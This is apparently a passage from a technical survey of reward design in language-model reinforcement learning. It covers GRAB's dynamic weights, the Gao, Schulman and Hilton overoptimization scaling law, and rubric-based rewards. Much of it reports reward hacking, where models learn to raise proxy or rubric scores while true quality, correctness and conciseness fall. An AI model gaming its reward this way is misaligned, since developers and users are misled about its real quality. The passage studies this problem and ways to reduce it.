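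*When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares a dynamic method, GRAB, with static weights for training a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. GRAB borrows MGDA's idea of the shortest mixture but applies it to the rewards in each group of answers instead of the gradients, which adds almost no computation. Without a search for weights, it roughly matched the accuracy of exhaustively tuned static weights and used 13% to 39% fewer tokens. Because the rewards in GRAB's calculation all have the same spread, the shortest mixture of two rewards always weights them equally. The method can therefore adapt only when at least three rewards still vary within a group.

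As in the image and translation experiments, the main benefit of dynamic weights is that they avoid a search for good static weights. Shorter answers at equal accuracy are an improvement, but there is little evidence that static weights couldn't achieve the same result.

### Reward overoptimization

Long reinforcement learning can lead to a form of overfitting called reward overoptimization. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model that trains against it for long enough learns to give answers that score well without being good. The reward keeps rising while true quality falls, much as validation loss rises in ordinary overfitting while training loss keeps falling.

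Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, made the first careful measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model of six billion parameters, called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then trained a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

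The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.7 and is back to its starting level at d = 7.4. For any α and β, the whole gain is gone at e, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak.

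Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger language model gained less from training than a smaller one but did not overoptimize more, and its quality peaked at about the same KL divergence.

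The drift penalty did not improve the best trade-off either. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL divergence, much like early stopping, with β determining the stopping point. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Ordinary early stopping would not catch this problem because it would score responses to new prompts with the same proxy, so the developer needs a better judge than the one used in training. The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

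An imperfect reward doesn't always produce a peak in the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample does no harm. The harm comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer.

### Rubrics in current models

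Many developers now use rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model uses to grade answers, and models overoptimize these too. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score of a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a harder set of questions at about step 240. It then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the rubric reward on the same questions kept rising, reaching 72%. The drop was larger on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%.

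The judge model is one source of error. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on health questions with a small GPT model as the judge. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the answers, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. The training reward went up while the panel's scores went down. The small judge had sometimes given high marks for information that was missing from the answer.

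Training on a rubric can also harm qualities the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with its starting point, using strong judges that did not see the rubric and scored answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubric rewarded answers for covering its listed points, so any quality it left out effectively had a weight of zero. On medical questions, a stronger checking model reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, but it could not reward qualities the rubric omitted.

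Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, though according to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) instead weights each answer's rubric score in the update by how far it can be trusted, which it estimates from a second, independent view of the answer. The resulting model scored higher than ordinary GRPO with an independent judge (0.317 compared with 0.271) but lower on the rubric (0.549 compared with 0.564), so choosing between the two by training reward would have picked the worse model.
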